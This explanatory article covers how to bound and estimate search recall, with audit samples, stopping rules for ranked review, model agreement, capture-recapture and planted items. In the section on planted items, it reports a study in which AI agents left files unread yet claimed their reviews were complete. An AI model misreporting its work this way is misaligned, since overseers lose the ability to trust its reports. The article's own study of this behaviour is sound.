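Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing two possible collections that give the same search results. Suppose the plant's engineer has judged all 60 retrieved reports and found 40 relevant. If none of the 9,940 excluded reports is relevant, recall is 100%. If all of them are relevant, recall is 40 ÷ 9,980, or 0.4%. The engineer has seen the same 60 reports in both cases, so any method that relies only on those judgments must give the same answer for both. To be correct in the second case, that answer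 must allow for 9,940 misses, so it can't provide a useful bound in the first.

The proof holds even if software can read every excluded report, as long as nobody judges any of them. No engineer expects all 9,940 to be relevant, but setting a tighter limit requires either judging some excluded reports or assuming something about them, such as that the search ranks most relevant reports near the top. If a whole group of relevant reports ranks at the bottom because the crew used a nickname for the valve, that assumption is false, and nobody could tell from the retrieved reports. Methods that compare what different searchers found also rely on assumptions.

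### How an audit sample works

An audit sample supplies the missing judgments. Lawyers call this an elusion test, because it looks for documents that eluded the search. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the search. The team fixes the query, index and cut-off, and also decides how many items to sample and how much confidence it wants.
2. List the excluded items. The plant has 9,940.
3. Draw a sample at random, giving every excluded item the same chance of selection.
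4. Judge the sampled items by the same standard as the retrieved ones.
5. Calculate an upper bound, which is the largest number of misses that could plausibly have produced so few relevant items in the sample.

"Plausibly" depends on an error probability δ, usually 5%. Suppose a share p of the excluded items is relevant. The chance that n random draws find none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to δ:

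upper bound on the share missed = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If the engineer judges 300 excluded reports and finds none relevant, the 95% confidence bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of reports judged, which gives 1% here. Multiplying the unrounded bound by 9,940 gives 98.8, so the plant's search could still have missed as many as 98 relevant reports.

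This formula treats the draws as independent, as if each report went back into the pile before the next draw. A real audit never judges the same report twice, so it learns slightly more. If N₀ excluded items include m relevant ones, the exact chance of finding none is:

C(N₀ − m, n) ÷ C(N₀, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bound is the largest m for which this chance is at least δ. For the plant, it is 97 instead of 98. When the sample contains relevant items, the same method uses the chance of finding that many or fewer. If the engineer found one relevant report among the 300, the bound would rise to 154.

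The 95% means that if many teams ran audits like this one, at most 5% would calculate a bound below the true number of misses. It is not the probability that this search missed 97 reports or fewer.

### What a clean sample proves about recall

The search found 40 relevant reports and may have missed 97, so the audit supports only a claim that recall is at least 40 ÷ 137, or 29%. That is a weak result for 300 judgments without a single miss. Larger samples do better:

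| Excluded reports judged, none relevant | Most misses still plausible | Recall is at least | Chance of a clean sample if the search missed ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97 | 29% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 59% | 35% |
| 2,370 | 10 | 80% | 7% |
| 5,000 | 4 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 9,443 | 0 | 100% | almost none |

To show that the search missed at most ten reports, the engineer would have to judge about 2,370 of the excluded reports and find none relevant. Ruling out even one miss would require judging 95% of the excluded reports.

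The plant's search missed ten reports, so its true recall is 80%. As the last column shows, a sample of 2,370 would contain none of those ten only 7% of the time. It would more often contain two or three. With two, the bound rises to about 24 misses, and the engineer can claim recall of only a little over 60%. To have a good chance of certifying 80% recall with a sample of this size, the plant would need a search whose true recall is considerably higher than 80%.

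If the team at the plant reported its best estimate of recall instead of a bound, a sample of 300 would be too small for the estimate ever to be close to the true 80%. The sample would usually contain no relevant reports, and the estimate would be 100%. If it contained one, the team would estimate 9,940 ÷ 300, or about 33 misses, and estimated recall would be 55%.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own search have a reason to sample less, because a small sample is less likely to turn up an embarrassing miss. Sample estimates of recall are also too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents and leaves the other 3,000 among 100,000 excluded ones. With samples of 100 documents from the retrieved set and 100 from the excluded set, the average estimate of recall is 31%,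 but the true recall is 25%. About one time in 20, the excluded sample contains no relevant documents and the estimate is 100%. The usual plus-or-minus margins don't correct for this because they are calculated as if errors were symmetric, and Webber found that they often exclude the true recall.

### Why rare items are expensive to audit

If a sample of 300 excluded items contains no relevant ones, up to 1% of a large excluded set could still be relevant, regardless of how many relevant items the search found. For the plant, that 1% is twice the number of relevant reports in the whole collection, so a low miss rate among excluded items does not mean high recall.

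In a worked example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, the same sample size goes much further. A search flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences, too many to judge in full, so the team takes two samples. The one from the excluded sentences gives an upper bound on the number missed, and the one from the flagged sentences gives a lower bound on the number found. Together they give a lower bound on recall:

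recall ≥ fewest relevant items found ÷ (fewest relevant items found + most relevant items missed)

Either bound could be wrong, so the team allows each a 2.5% chance of error, which keeps the total at 5%. Of 500 flagged sentences in the sample, 100 are relevant, so the search found at least 4,983 relevant sentences. The result then depends on the 300 excluded sentences:

| Relevant sentences in the excluded sample | Most misses still plausible | Recall is at least |
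|---|---|---|
| 0 | 853 | 85% |
| 1 | 1,287 | 79% |
| 2 | 1,668 | 75% |

This search may have missed 853 items, nearly nine times as many as the plant's search, but that is few compared with the thousands it found. So 300 clean judgments support a claim of 85% recall for this search, compared with 29% for the plant's.

Another design tests recall directly. The team randomly samples the whole collection, keeps the relevant items and checks how many of them the search had retrieved. If it retrieved all of 29 randomly chosen relevant items, recall is at least 90% with 95% confidence. Only one in 200 of the plant's reports is relevant, so the engineer would have to judge about 5,800 to find 29 relevant ones. The engineer can't substitute relevant reports from the search results, because the search has already found all of those.

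### Could a cleverer audit need fewer judgments?

An audit could choose each report based on the previous ones, or use everything the engineer learned from the retrieved reports. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no such design avoids the basic sampling requirement.

Suppose an audit opens T excluded reports, finds nothing relevant and certifies that the search missed fewer than m. Now hide m relevant reports at random among the N₀ excluded ones. The chance that the audit opens any of them is at most T × m ÷ N₀. If it opens none, everything it reads is the same as before, so it follows the same steps and issues the same certificate, which is now false. To keep false certificates rare, T has to be large enough to make a hidden report likely to turn up:

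average T ≥ (1 − β − δ) × N₀ ÷ m

Here δ is the allowed chance of a false certificate, and β is the allowed chance of refusing a certificate to a search that missed nothing. To certify at most ten misses, the plant must rule out 11 or more. With β and δ both at 5%, the minimum is 0.9 × 9,940 ÷ 11, or about 813 judgments. The simple random sample needs 2,370, so no design could reduce the number of judgments by more than about two-thirds. Halving m doubles the minimum.

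The theorem covers audits that must be valid wherever the relevant reports are. A team that assumes nearly all misses rank just below the cut-off can make fewer judgments, but its claim then depends on that assumption. A team can also divide the excluded reports into groups, by rank or year for example, and sample each group separately. This can tighten the bound if the misses are concentrated in one small group. If no sample contains a miss, the bound is no tighter than one from a single random sample, because the team has to divide its 5% allowance for error among the groups.

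### Why an audit can be used only once

Suppose the engineer's sample of 300 contains one relevant report, "Gate jammed open". The engineer adds "jammed" to the query, and the search now finds that report. The engineer can't then treat the remaining 299, none of which is relevant, as a clean sample and lower the bound from 154 to about 97, because the search was changed to fit the sample. The new query is certain to find the one miss that the audit exposed, but it may find none of the others.

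Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require that judgments used to design a search not also be used to certify it. Even learning only that an audit failed counts as using its judgments for design, if the team changes the search in response. The team can use the old sample freely to improve the query, but has to draw a new sample to test the result.

Drawing new samples until one is clean doesn't work either. A search that missed 98 reports has about a 5% chance of passing an audit of 300. If the team audits the same search ten times, the chance of at least one clean sample is about 40%. The team should therefore mention any earlier attempts when it presents the audit results.

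A team can compare several versions of a search if it chooses them all in advance and allows for the number of comparisons. In another example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, three versions flag 15%, 30% and 38% of a collection, and a separate audit of 300 unflagged items for each version finds nothing relevant. The 5% allowance for error is split equally among the three bounds, so the relevant items missed are at most 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the collection. If the target is 1%, the team should choose the version that flags 30%, which meets the target with the least reading.

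The number of judgments needed per version grows slowly with the number of versions tested. Certifying that at most 1% of the excluded items are relevant takes 299 sampled items, all judged irrelevant, if the team tests one version, and 528 for each version if it tests ten. The team can avoid this increase if each version returns everything that the narrower ones return and the target is fixed beforehand. It tests the broadest version first, moves to progressively narrower ones until one fails, and keeps the last that passed. Each test can then use the full 5% error allowance, because the team can end up with a bad version only if the broadest bad version passes by chance.

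### What mistaken judgments do to the bound

All of these figures assume that the judge is always right. If the judge overlooks some relevant items in the excluded sample, a clean sample means less. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a correction for a judge who recognises every kind of relevant item with at least some known probability:

corrected bound = bound from the sample ÷ lowest chance of recognising a relevant item

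If that chance is 80%, the plant's bound rises from 0.99% to 1.24% of the excluded reports. The search could then have missed up to 123 relevant reports, so the engineer can claim recall of only about 25%.

The chance must hold for every relevant item, because an average isn't enough if the judge tends to miss the same items as the search. If neither can match the crew's nickname to the valve, the judge's chance of recognising reports that use it is close to zero, however large the sample. A team should therefore test its judge on relevant items that resemble likely misses, as well as on typical ones.

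Mistakes in the other direction, where a judge accepts irrelevant items, make the bound too cautious, and the effect can be large when relevant items are rare. A judge who wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant reports would accept about three of the 300. The calculation would then allow for about 250 misses and support recall of only about 14%. An expert can fix this by rechecking just those three reports. In the sample of retrieved items, however, false acceptances make recall look better than it is, because they inflate the number of relevant items the search appears to have found, and the correction above does not apply.

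At the token price used earlier, a language model could judge 2,370 reports for about $15, so price need not prevent an audit. It is harder to know how often the model misses a relevant report. Having it judge all 9,940 excluded reports would not answer this, because that amounts to a second search, and someone would still have to sample the reports it rejects.

### When can reviewers stop reading a ranked list?

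So far the search has had a fixed cut-off. In many legal and medical reviews, people instead read down a ranked list and decide as they go when to stop. Often an active learning tool such as RAL keeps reordering the unread documents as they read. Reviewers save work only if they stop before the end, but at that point they don't know how many relevant documents remain.

A popular rule is to stop after a set number of irrelevant documents in a row, such as 50. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested this rule on 21 sets of documents from past reviews, with a target of 95% recall. The rule saved 41% of the reading on average but missed the target in 39% of runs. Many irrelevant documents in a row suggest that relevant ones are rare among the rest, but if even 2% of 10,000 unread documents are relevant, the reviewer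 misses 200.

They propose a test based on the same mathematics as the audit sample. Suppose the plant's engineer wants 90% recall and has read 500 reports, of which 45 are relevant:

1. Calculate how many relevant reports would have to remain for recall to be below the target. If five remain, recall is 45 ÷ 50, exactly 90%. If six remain, it is 45 ÷ 51, or 88%. The engineer therefore needs to rule out six or more.
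2. Stop following the ranking and read the remaining 9,500 reports in random order.
3. After each report, calculate the chance of having found so few relevant ones if six had remained. Any relevant report found along the way counts towards recall, which changes the number to rule out.
4. Stop when that chance falls below 5%.

If no more relevant reports turn up, the engineer can stop after checking about 3,700 at random. The number of judgments needed again depends on how rare relevant documents are. One of the review collections had 5,999 documents, only 47 of them relevant. By the time the reviewers had found 45, they had reached their target, but they still had to rule out three or more misses among the 5,029 remaining documents. By the same formula, this takes about 3,200 judgments that turn up nothing relevant. In another collection, with 240 relevant documents, they had to rule out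 13 or more misses among 3,369 remaining documents, which takes only about 700.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also tried a shortcut that keeps reading in ranked order and treats the most recent documents as if they were a random sample. This is cautious as long as the ranking is no worse than chance at putting relevant documents first. The results of 100 runs on each collection were:

| Stopping rule | Runs that missed 95% recall | Average reading saved |
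|---|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant documents in a row | 39% | 41% |
| Statistical test, random order | 3.3% | 15% |
| Statistical test, ranked order | 1.0% | 17% |

The shortcut did better than the random version on both measures, but its assumption could fail if the ranking places a group of relevant documents last, such as reports that use a nickname. The random version doesn't depend on the ranking. Both versions test repeatedly, so they have more than one chance to stop too early, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not formally correct for this. Still, in a million simulated samples for each of six scenarios, the random version stopped too early very close to 5% of the time, as intended.

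Simple stopping rules remain common. In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) ran 35,000 simulated reviews on five collections, using the screening tool ASReview. Finding every relevant study required reading an average of 2.9% of one collection and 76.9% of another, so no fixed percentage would suit both. They also tested a rule that estimates the number of relevant studies from an initial random sample and stops the review once that many have been found. This rule worked reliably in only 2% of the simulations. In about 40% the estimate was too high, so the reviewer would have read everything, and in the rest it was too low, so the reviewer would have missed at least one relevant study. Finding every relevant study is a stricter standard than 95% recall, but in one simulation the rule missed 84 of them.

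Kempny and colleagues also describe a real review in which the researchers stopped after 100 irrelevant papers in a row, leaving more than 32,000 unread. The researchers later checked the reference lists of the studies they had included and found more relevant papers among those they had excluded.

Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues argue in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024) that a sound stopping rule should let the user set a recall target, give a confidence level for having reached it, and have no settings that the user could choose well only by knowing the outcome. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents meets none of these criteria. Of 96 published reviews that excluded records automatically, 57 did not state their stopping rule, so readers could not check it, according to *Artificial Intelligence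 and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025).

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Meeting a recall target can require more reading than answering the question does. In two 2026 papers, Aaron Fletcher and Mark Stevenson propose stopping when further documents are unlikely to change the decision.

*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* applies this idea to reviews of medical tests. The reviewer wants to know whether a test's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, is above 75%. After each relevant study, the method updates its estimate of the sensitivity and a 95% margin of error, and it stops when the whole range is on one side of 75%. A second version asks whether the test's false positive rate is below 10%. The table compares the method with the full evidence for 135 questions, and with an older rule that stops when the rate of new relevant studies drops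 sharply:

| Question and rule | Same conclusion as the full evidence | Recall | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, confidence-based | 92.6% | 42% | 74% |
| Sensitivity, drop in new studies | 98.1% | 91% | 75% |
| False positives, confidence-based | 97.0% | 31% | 85% |
| False positives, drop in new studies | 99.3% | 91% | 75% |

These results show that a reviewer can often reach the right conclusion with less than half of the relevant studies. They are weaker evidence for the new confidence-based rule. For sensitivity, the older rule saved as much reading, found more than twice as many of the relevant studies and agreed with the full evidence more often. The confidence-based rule's advantage is that it tends not to stop when the evidence is inconclusive. For sensitivity, it stopped or continued appropriately for 80% of the questions, compared with 59% for the older rule.

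Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, also take into account the cost of reading. Their rule is to read the next document only if:

chance that it provides decisive evidence × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it

Knowing the truth is most valuable when the decision is uncertain and a mistake would do serious harm. In a patent search, for example, a single earlier publication of the same invention is enough to defeat an application. Suppose the reader starts out 50% sure that such a publication exists, knowing the truth is worth 0.25 units, and the effort of reading a document is 0.001 units. If the top document has a 5% chance of being decisive, reading it is worth 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125, which is more than the effort, so the reader continues. After several documents with no result, the reader is only 10% sure, and knowing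 the truth is worth 0.05. If the next document has a 0.1% chance of being decisive, reading it is worth 0.00005, which is less than the effort, so the reader stops.

They tested this on 1,000 patent applications, half of which had an earlier publication to find. With the most cautious of three settings for declaring that one exists, the results were:

| Stopping rule | Documents read on average | Recall | Correct decisions |
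|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-theoretic | 3.4 | 8% | 89.1% |
| Fixed limit of 100 documents | 100 | 27% | 95.8% |
| Rule that certifies a recall target | 2,148 | 29% | 100% |

Fletcher and Stevenson conclude that their rule is the best value, which is true at the costs they chose, but those costs largely determine the result. At 0.001 per document, reading 2,148 documents costs more than any of the decisions is worth. The break-even point is the extra reading divided by the extra correct decisions. Reading 100 documents is better than reading 3.4 if a wrong decision costs more than about 1,400 times as much as reading one document, and certifying a recall target is better than reading 3.4 if that ratio is above about 19,700.

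The 89.1% figure also does not show where the mistakes are. With this setting, the rule declares that an earlier publication exists only after finding one, so it never wrongly rejects a sound application. All of its errors are therefore among the 500 applications that had an earlier publication, about 22% of which it wrongly cleared.

Stopping rules that aim for recall can waste effort by reading more documents than the conclusion needs. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trained a model to stop near a recall target chosen by the user. When Fletcher and Stevenson tested it on medical reviews, it found every relevant study and reached every correct conclusion, but it read about 6,000 documents per question. One of Fletcher and Stevenson's own rules, on the cautious setting, read 465 and was right 94% of the time. A fixed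 limit of 100 documents did best when they assumed that weak evidence was enough to act on.

A decision-theoretic rule uses earlier searches to estimate each document's chance of being relevant. Unlike an audit sample, it puts no bound on the number of misses. If the plant used such a rule when searching for whether the valve had ever failed to close, a "no" would depend on those estimates. If reports of this valve's failures rank lower than the relevant reports did in earlier searches, the rule will stop the search too soon, and the engineer won't be able to tell from the reports returned.

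## What can be learned without sampling the excluded items?

An audit sample can take thousands of judgments when relevant items are rare, so teams often turn to evidence that is easier to collect. They can check whether several searchers (people, search methods or agents) agree, compare what each one found, plant items they know are relevant, or reword the query. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) work out what some of this evidence could show with unlimited data. In their setting, several agents pass items to a human assessor, who judges only those items.

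### Agreement between models

A report that five models all reject may still be relevant, especially if the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose each model misses 20% of relevant reports. All five will miss a relevant report only 0.03% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they share weaknesses that make them miss the same reports.

Chang and Zhang's theorem covers models with a shared representation, meaning their outputs depend on relevance only through features they all pick up. Suppose 100 of the plant's reports use a crew nickname that could mean either of two valves, and nothing else in the text shows which. In 30 of them it means V-101, the valve the engineer is asking about. The models can't tell these 30 from the other 70, so any way of combining their outputs will make at least 30 errors on average, no matter how many models with the same limitation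 are added.

The theorem also shows that we can't tell from the models' outputs whether their consensus is right. The models would produce the same outputs whether the nickname meant V-101 in all 100 reports or in none, so a unanimous rejection could be completely right or completely wrong. The theorem doesn't apply to a searcher with other information, such as a crew member who knows the nickname.

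Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert this kind of correlation into an effective number of judges:

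effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

In one study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56)). Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But a majority vote of all 11 was right less often than a vote of the first three (91.5% against 93.3%), because the small models were less accurate.

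Models from different companies do not necessarily make independent errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

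Agreement between models can still be a useful sign that an answer is right, as *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues, but it fails when the models share a convention. In one of the paper's cases, four models all gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

A majority vote also discards what only one model noticed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When recall matters most, a team should therefore send the assessor every item that any model accepts. Chang and Zhang also recommend doing this and recording which agent found each item.

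### Estimating misses from overlap

That record makes another kind of evidence available. In the earlier hybrid search example, keyword search found 30 of the plant's relevant reports, semantic search found 32, and 22 of these were the same. The number that both missed is unknown:

| | Semantic search found | Semantic search missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search found | 22 | 8 |
| Keyword search missed | 10 | x |

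If the two searches are independent, the ratio of keyword finds to keyword misses should be the same in both columns. Then 22 ÷ 10 = 8 ÷ x, which gives:

x = 8 × 10 ÷ 22 = 3.6

The capture-recapture method estimates how many items two searchers both missed by multiplying the number that only the first found by the number that only the second found, then dividing by the number that both found. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to 1896, when Petersen devised it to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord. They also show that the standard formulas often give estimates that are too small.

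The method works best when the searchers fail for different reasons. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, searched one medical journal for reports of randomised trials, once through a database and once by hand. The database search missed trials that had poor index entries or unclear abstracts, while the people searching by hand overlooked some. They estimated that there were 160 trials, including two that both searches had missed (95% confidence interval zero to six).

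Other searches look much less complete. Kastner, Straus and colleagues applied the method to a review that had found 1,246 potentially relevant articles, and estimated that 1,838 existed. After reading the full texts, the reviewers had found 42 of an estimated 49 relevant trials. Kastner and colleagues say more studies are needed before reviewers use such estimates to decide when to stop searching.

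### A lower bound on misses

The plant's two searches missed ten reports, more than the estimated 3.6. The estimate is too low because the searches aren't independent. Some reports are easy for both to find, such as those that use the usual words for the fault, and others are hard for both. Keyword search found 69% of the reports that semantic search found, but only 44% of those that semantic search missed.

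This pattern is called positive dependence. As long as each searcher is at least as likely to find a relevant item the other found as one the other missed, the capture-recapture figure is still a lower limit on the number of misses. For the plant, that limit is 3.6 reports, so the searches must have missed at least four, and recall is at most 40 ÷ 44, or 91%.

The result is an upper limit on recall, so a low result shows that the search is poor, but recall may still be low when the result is high. Reports that neither search can find, such as "Gate jammed open", don't change the three known numbers in the table, however many of them there are, so the overlap can't show whether they exist.

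Positive dependence is plausible for many pairs of searches. Velev and Spitz (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, identified the hardest tenth of queries for each of 33 search models. On a large set of web questions, two general-purpose embedding models typically shared about two-thirds of their hardest queries, compared with a tenth by chance. Models of different types shared fewer, so Velev and Spitz recommend combining different types. These figures describe queries rather than individual documents, but they suggest that similar models tend to fail together.

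Chang and Zhang illustrate the bound with an invented conference that receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers forward 200 of them to human experts, who accept 120, so precision is 60%. The experts have not judged the other 800 papers, so recall could be anywhere from 13% (120 ÷ 920), if all 800 deserve acceptance, to 100%, if none do.

The record of who passed on each accepted paper narrows this range:

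| Reviewers who passed on the paper | Accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Only reviewer 1 | 30 |
| Only reviewer 2 | 30 |
| Only reviewer 3 | 30 |
| Exactly two reviewers | 18 (6 for each pair) |
| All three | 12 |

Among the papers that reviewer 3 did not forward, reviewer 1 alone found 30 of the accepted ones, reviewer 2 alone found 30, and both found 6. If reviewers 1 and 2 tended to find the same papers (positive dependence), the three reviewers together missed at least 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150 acceptable papers. Recall is then at most 120 ÷ (120 + 150), or 44%, and its full range is 13% to 44%.

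Another way to divide the reviewers, comparing reviewer 1 with the other two combined, gives a bound of only about 83 misses. If the assumption holds for every division, the highest bound applies. Chang and Zhang treat the counts as exact, but a small overlap can vary by chance. If reviewers 1 and 2 had shared four of these papers instead of six, the bound would have been 225.

### When searchers specialise

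The bound can be badly wrong when searchers cover different parts of a collection. Suppose half of the plant's 50 relevant reports are in its repair records and half are in its inspection records. One agent specialises in repairs and finds 22 of the repair reports, plus two inspection reports. The other does the reverse. Both agents find the same four reports, and each finds 20 that the other misses. The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 4 = 100 misses and a recall of at most 31%. The agents actually find 44 of the 50 reports, so they miss six and recall is 88%.

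Chang and Zhang advise applying the bound within each specialism. For the repair records, the repair agent alone found 20 reports, the inspection agent alone found none, and both found two. The bound is then zero missed reports, which is valid but useless, since three were actually missed.

The same problem occurs in medicine. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture* used three sources to estimate the number of breast cancer cases in a population. Two of them, a screening programme and a record of cases discussed at medical team meetings, implied 958 cases. The researchers needed the third source to test whether these two were independent, and found that they overlapped less than independent sources would. When they merged the first two and compared the combined list with the third, the estimate fell to 803.

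### What one more searcher can add

The same records can show whether another searcher is worth paying for. Suppose the conference adds a fourth AI reviewer that is interchangeable with the first three. Each of the three has found 30 acceptable papers that the other two missed. The fourth should do no better, because it would have to find papers that three others missed, rather than two. Chang and Zhang's bound is:

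new relevant items ≤ relevant items that exactly one searcher found ÷ number of searchers = 90 ÷ 3 = 30

If the conference can get 200 more expert reviews, it could instead have experts judge a sample of 192 of the 800 excluded papers. Their judgments would be enough to estimate the number of missed papers to within about 50, with 95% confidence. If at least 150 acceptable papers are missing, the sample should also include at least 36 of them, more than the fourth reviewer could add. But using the fourth reviewer could require far fewer than 192 expert reviews, because experts would judge only the papers that reviewer newly passed on to them.

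*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) uses a similar calculation for software testing, dividing the number of bugs that users have encountered exactly once by the total number of encounters. On average, this ratio is at least as high as the chance that the next encounter will reveal an undiscovered bug. In simulations with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the ratio averaged 29% and the true chance was 28%.

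Neither bound applies to a new kind of searcher. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave several models the same 12 pieces of software to search for security bugs. In three successive periods with equal budgets, Grok found 18, 6 and 1 new bugs. Sol found 116 bugs in the same software, including 43 in the last period, so Grok's falling counts did not mean that few bugs were left.

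### Planted items

A team can add relevant items of its own to the collection and count how many the search returns. The plant's engineer could write 29 reports of the valve failing to close, add them to a copy of the collection to keep invented failures out of the real records, and have a colleague run the search. If the search returns all 29, recall for reports like these is at least 90% with 95% confidence. Finding 29 real reports by random sampling would take about 5,800 judgments.

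A planted item that does not come back is proof of a fault, and the team can trace where the system lost it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in sets of files and asked 12 models to review them. Before the test, they made three checks on each defect:

- A model that saw only the relevant files reported the defect.
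- The model did not report it once the researchers had removed the problem.
- Identifying the defect required every file that they had listed as evidence for it.

Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered their context, but only 1.8% of the time otherwise. Logging what an agent read therefore helps distinguish a failure to retrieve evidence from a failure to use it. Agents' own accounts of their work were unreliable. According to the logs, the agent left at least one file completely unread in 68% of runs, and in about half of those it claimed that the review was complete.

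Planted items can be easier to find than real ones, which is their main weakness. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to check code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while the real bugs came from code generators whose output was meant to look right. The models were reviewing code rather than searching for it, but invented reports can have the same flaw, because an engineer who has the search in mind will probably write "valve stuck" more often than the crew does.

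Having a language model write the planted items can introduce a different bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, mixed human-written passages with a language model's paraphrases of them and compared how well search models ranked each kind. On scientific texts, Contriever initially favoured the human versions, with a score of 27.7 against 22.7 for the top result. After training on MS MARCO, a standard set of web search questions, it favoured the paraphrases by 31.0 to 24.0. Models without this training had no consistent preference. A team that uses a language model to write its planted items may therefore overestimate recall, depending on its search model.

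The best starting point is a real relevant report with the names and dates changed. If there are too few of these, several people who haven't seen the query can describe the fault in their own words. Some planted items should use the crew's nickname, contain misspellings or mention the fault only once in a long report. The team should then count the results for each kind separately, as in this invented example:

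| Kind of planted report | Planted | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the words of the query | 10 | 10 |
| Uses synonyms | 10 | 8 |
| Names the valve several pages before the fault | 10 | 6 |
| Uses the crew's nickname | 10 | 1 |

The overall figure, 25 of 40, is a poor estimate of recall because the engineer chose how many reports of each kind to plant. The last row is more useful because it shows that the search rarely finds reports that use the nickname, however many real ones there are.

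Planted items can also vary in realism. *BuggyMLE* (2026) grades planted software bugs from 1, for obvious sabotage with invented comments to justify it, to 5, for mistakes that a competent programmer could honestly make. Catching only the obvious sabotage is a much easier test for a search or review than catching the realistic mistakes. Even good planted items test only for the kinds of miss that someone thought of.

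### Known items from another source

Real relevant items avoid some of these problems, provided that they come from somewhere other than the search being tested. People who review medical and scientific literature use them to calculate relative recall:

relative recall = known relevant items that the search found ÷ known relevant items in the collection

Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, describe the procedure:

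1. Before designing the search, collect relevant studies from varied sources, such as older reviews, experts' recommendations and reference lists.
2. Look up each study in the database by its identifier.
3. Set aside any that the database does not contain, since no query could find them there.
4. Run the search and count how many of the remaining studies it returns.
5. Work out why it missed the others.

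The plant's engineer could use warranty claims, orders for spare parts or the crew's memories to identify failures, then look up the matching reports. If there are 12 matching reports and the search returned 11, relative recall is 92%. But a failure that led to a warranty claim may have a longer and clearer report than most, so recall for the other reports could be lower.

Relative recall has the same weakness as capture-recapture because it uses the same numbers. If the engineer treats the 32 reports that semantic search found as the known items, keyword search has a relative recall of 22 ÷ 32, or 69%. This is higher than its true recall of 60% because some reports are easy for both searches to find.

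The known items may even come from the method being tested. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three versions of a standard search for clinical trials and reported relative recall of 91% to 98%. The known trials came from 105 medical reviews that had used the standard search. The reviewers had also searched in other ways, but trials that the standard search tended to miss were probably less likely to be among the known trials.

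As with an audit sample, known items no longer give a fair test of a search that has been changed to find them. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* listed 30 important articles and revised its search terms to retrieve them. The final search found 29, which the paper reported as 96.7% comprehensiveness, but recall for other articles could be much lower. The researchers could have used half of the list to improve the search and the other half for a final test.

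Relative recall takes little work to measure, but reviewers rarely report it. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews from 2022 and 100 review plans from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. Only one in each group mentioned testing the search against known studies. Reviewers have not agreed on how many known studies a test needs or what share of them a search must find. Lagisz and colleagues also note that nobody can check directly whether the known studies are representative.

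### Reworded queries

The easiest test needs no known items. If two queries mean the same thing, a search should return the same relevant items for both, so any relevant item that only one query returns is one the other missed. In the earlier example of an agent's repeated searches, "valve stuck" returned 18 relevant reports and "valve failed to close" returned 17, but only 8 were the same. Capture-recapture gives a bound of 10 × 9 ÷ 8, or about 11 more relevant reports that both queries missed. The true number was 23, but the bound was enough to show that the search was far from complete.

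Rewording searches can also expose errors outside the search itself. *Modular literature review* reports 29 reworded searches run to check a finished literature review. They found four records that the review would probably have missed. A reviewer had wrongly rejected one, two had abstracts that left out important details, and the researchers could find no reason why the search had missed the fourth.

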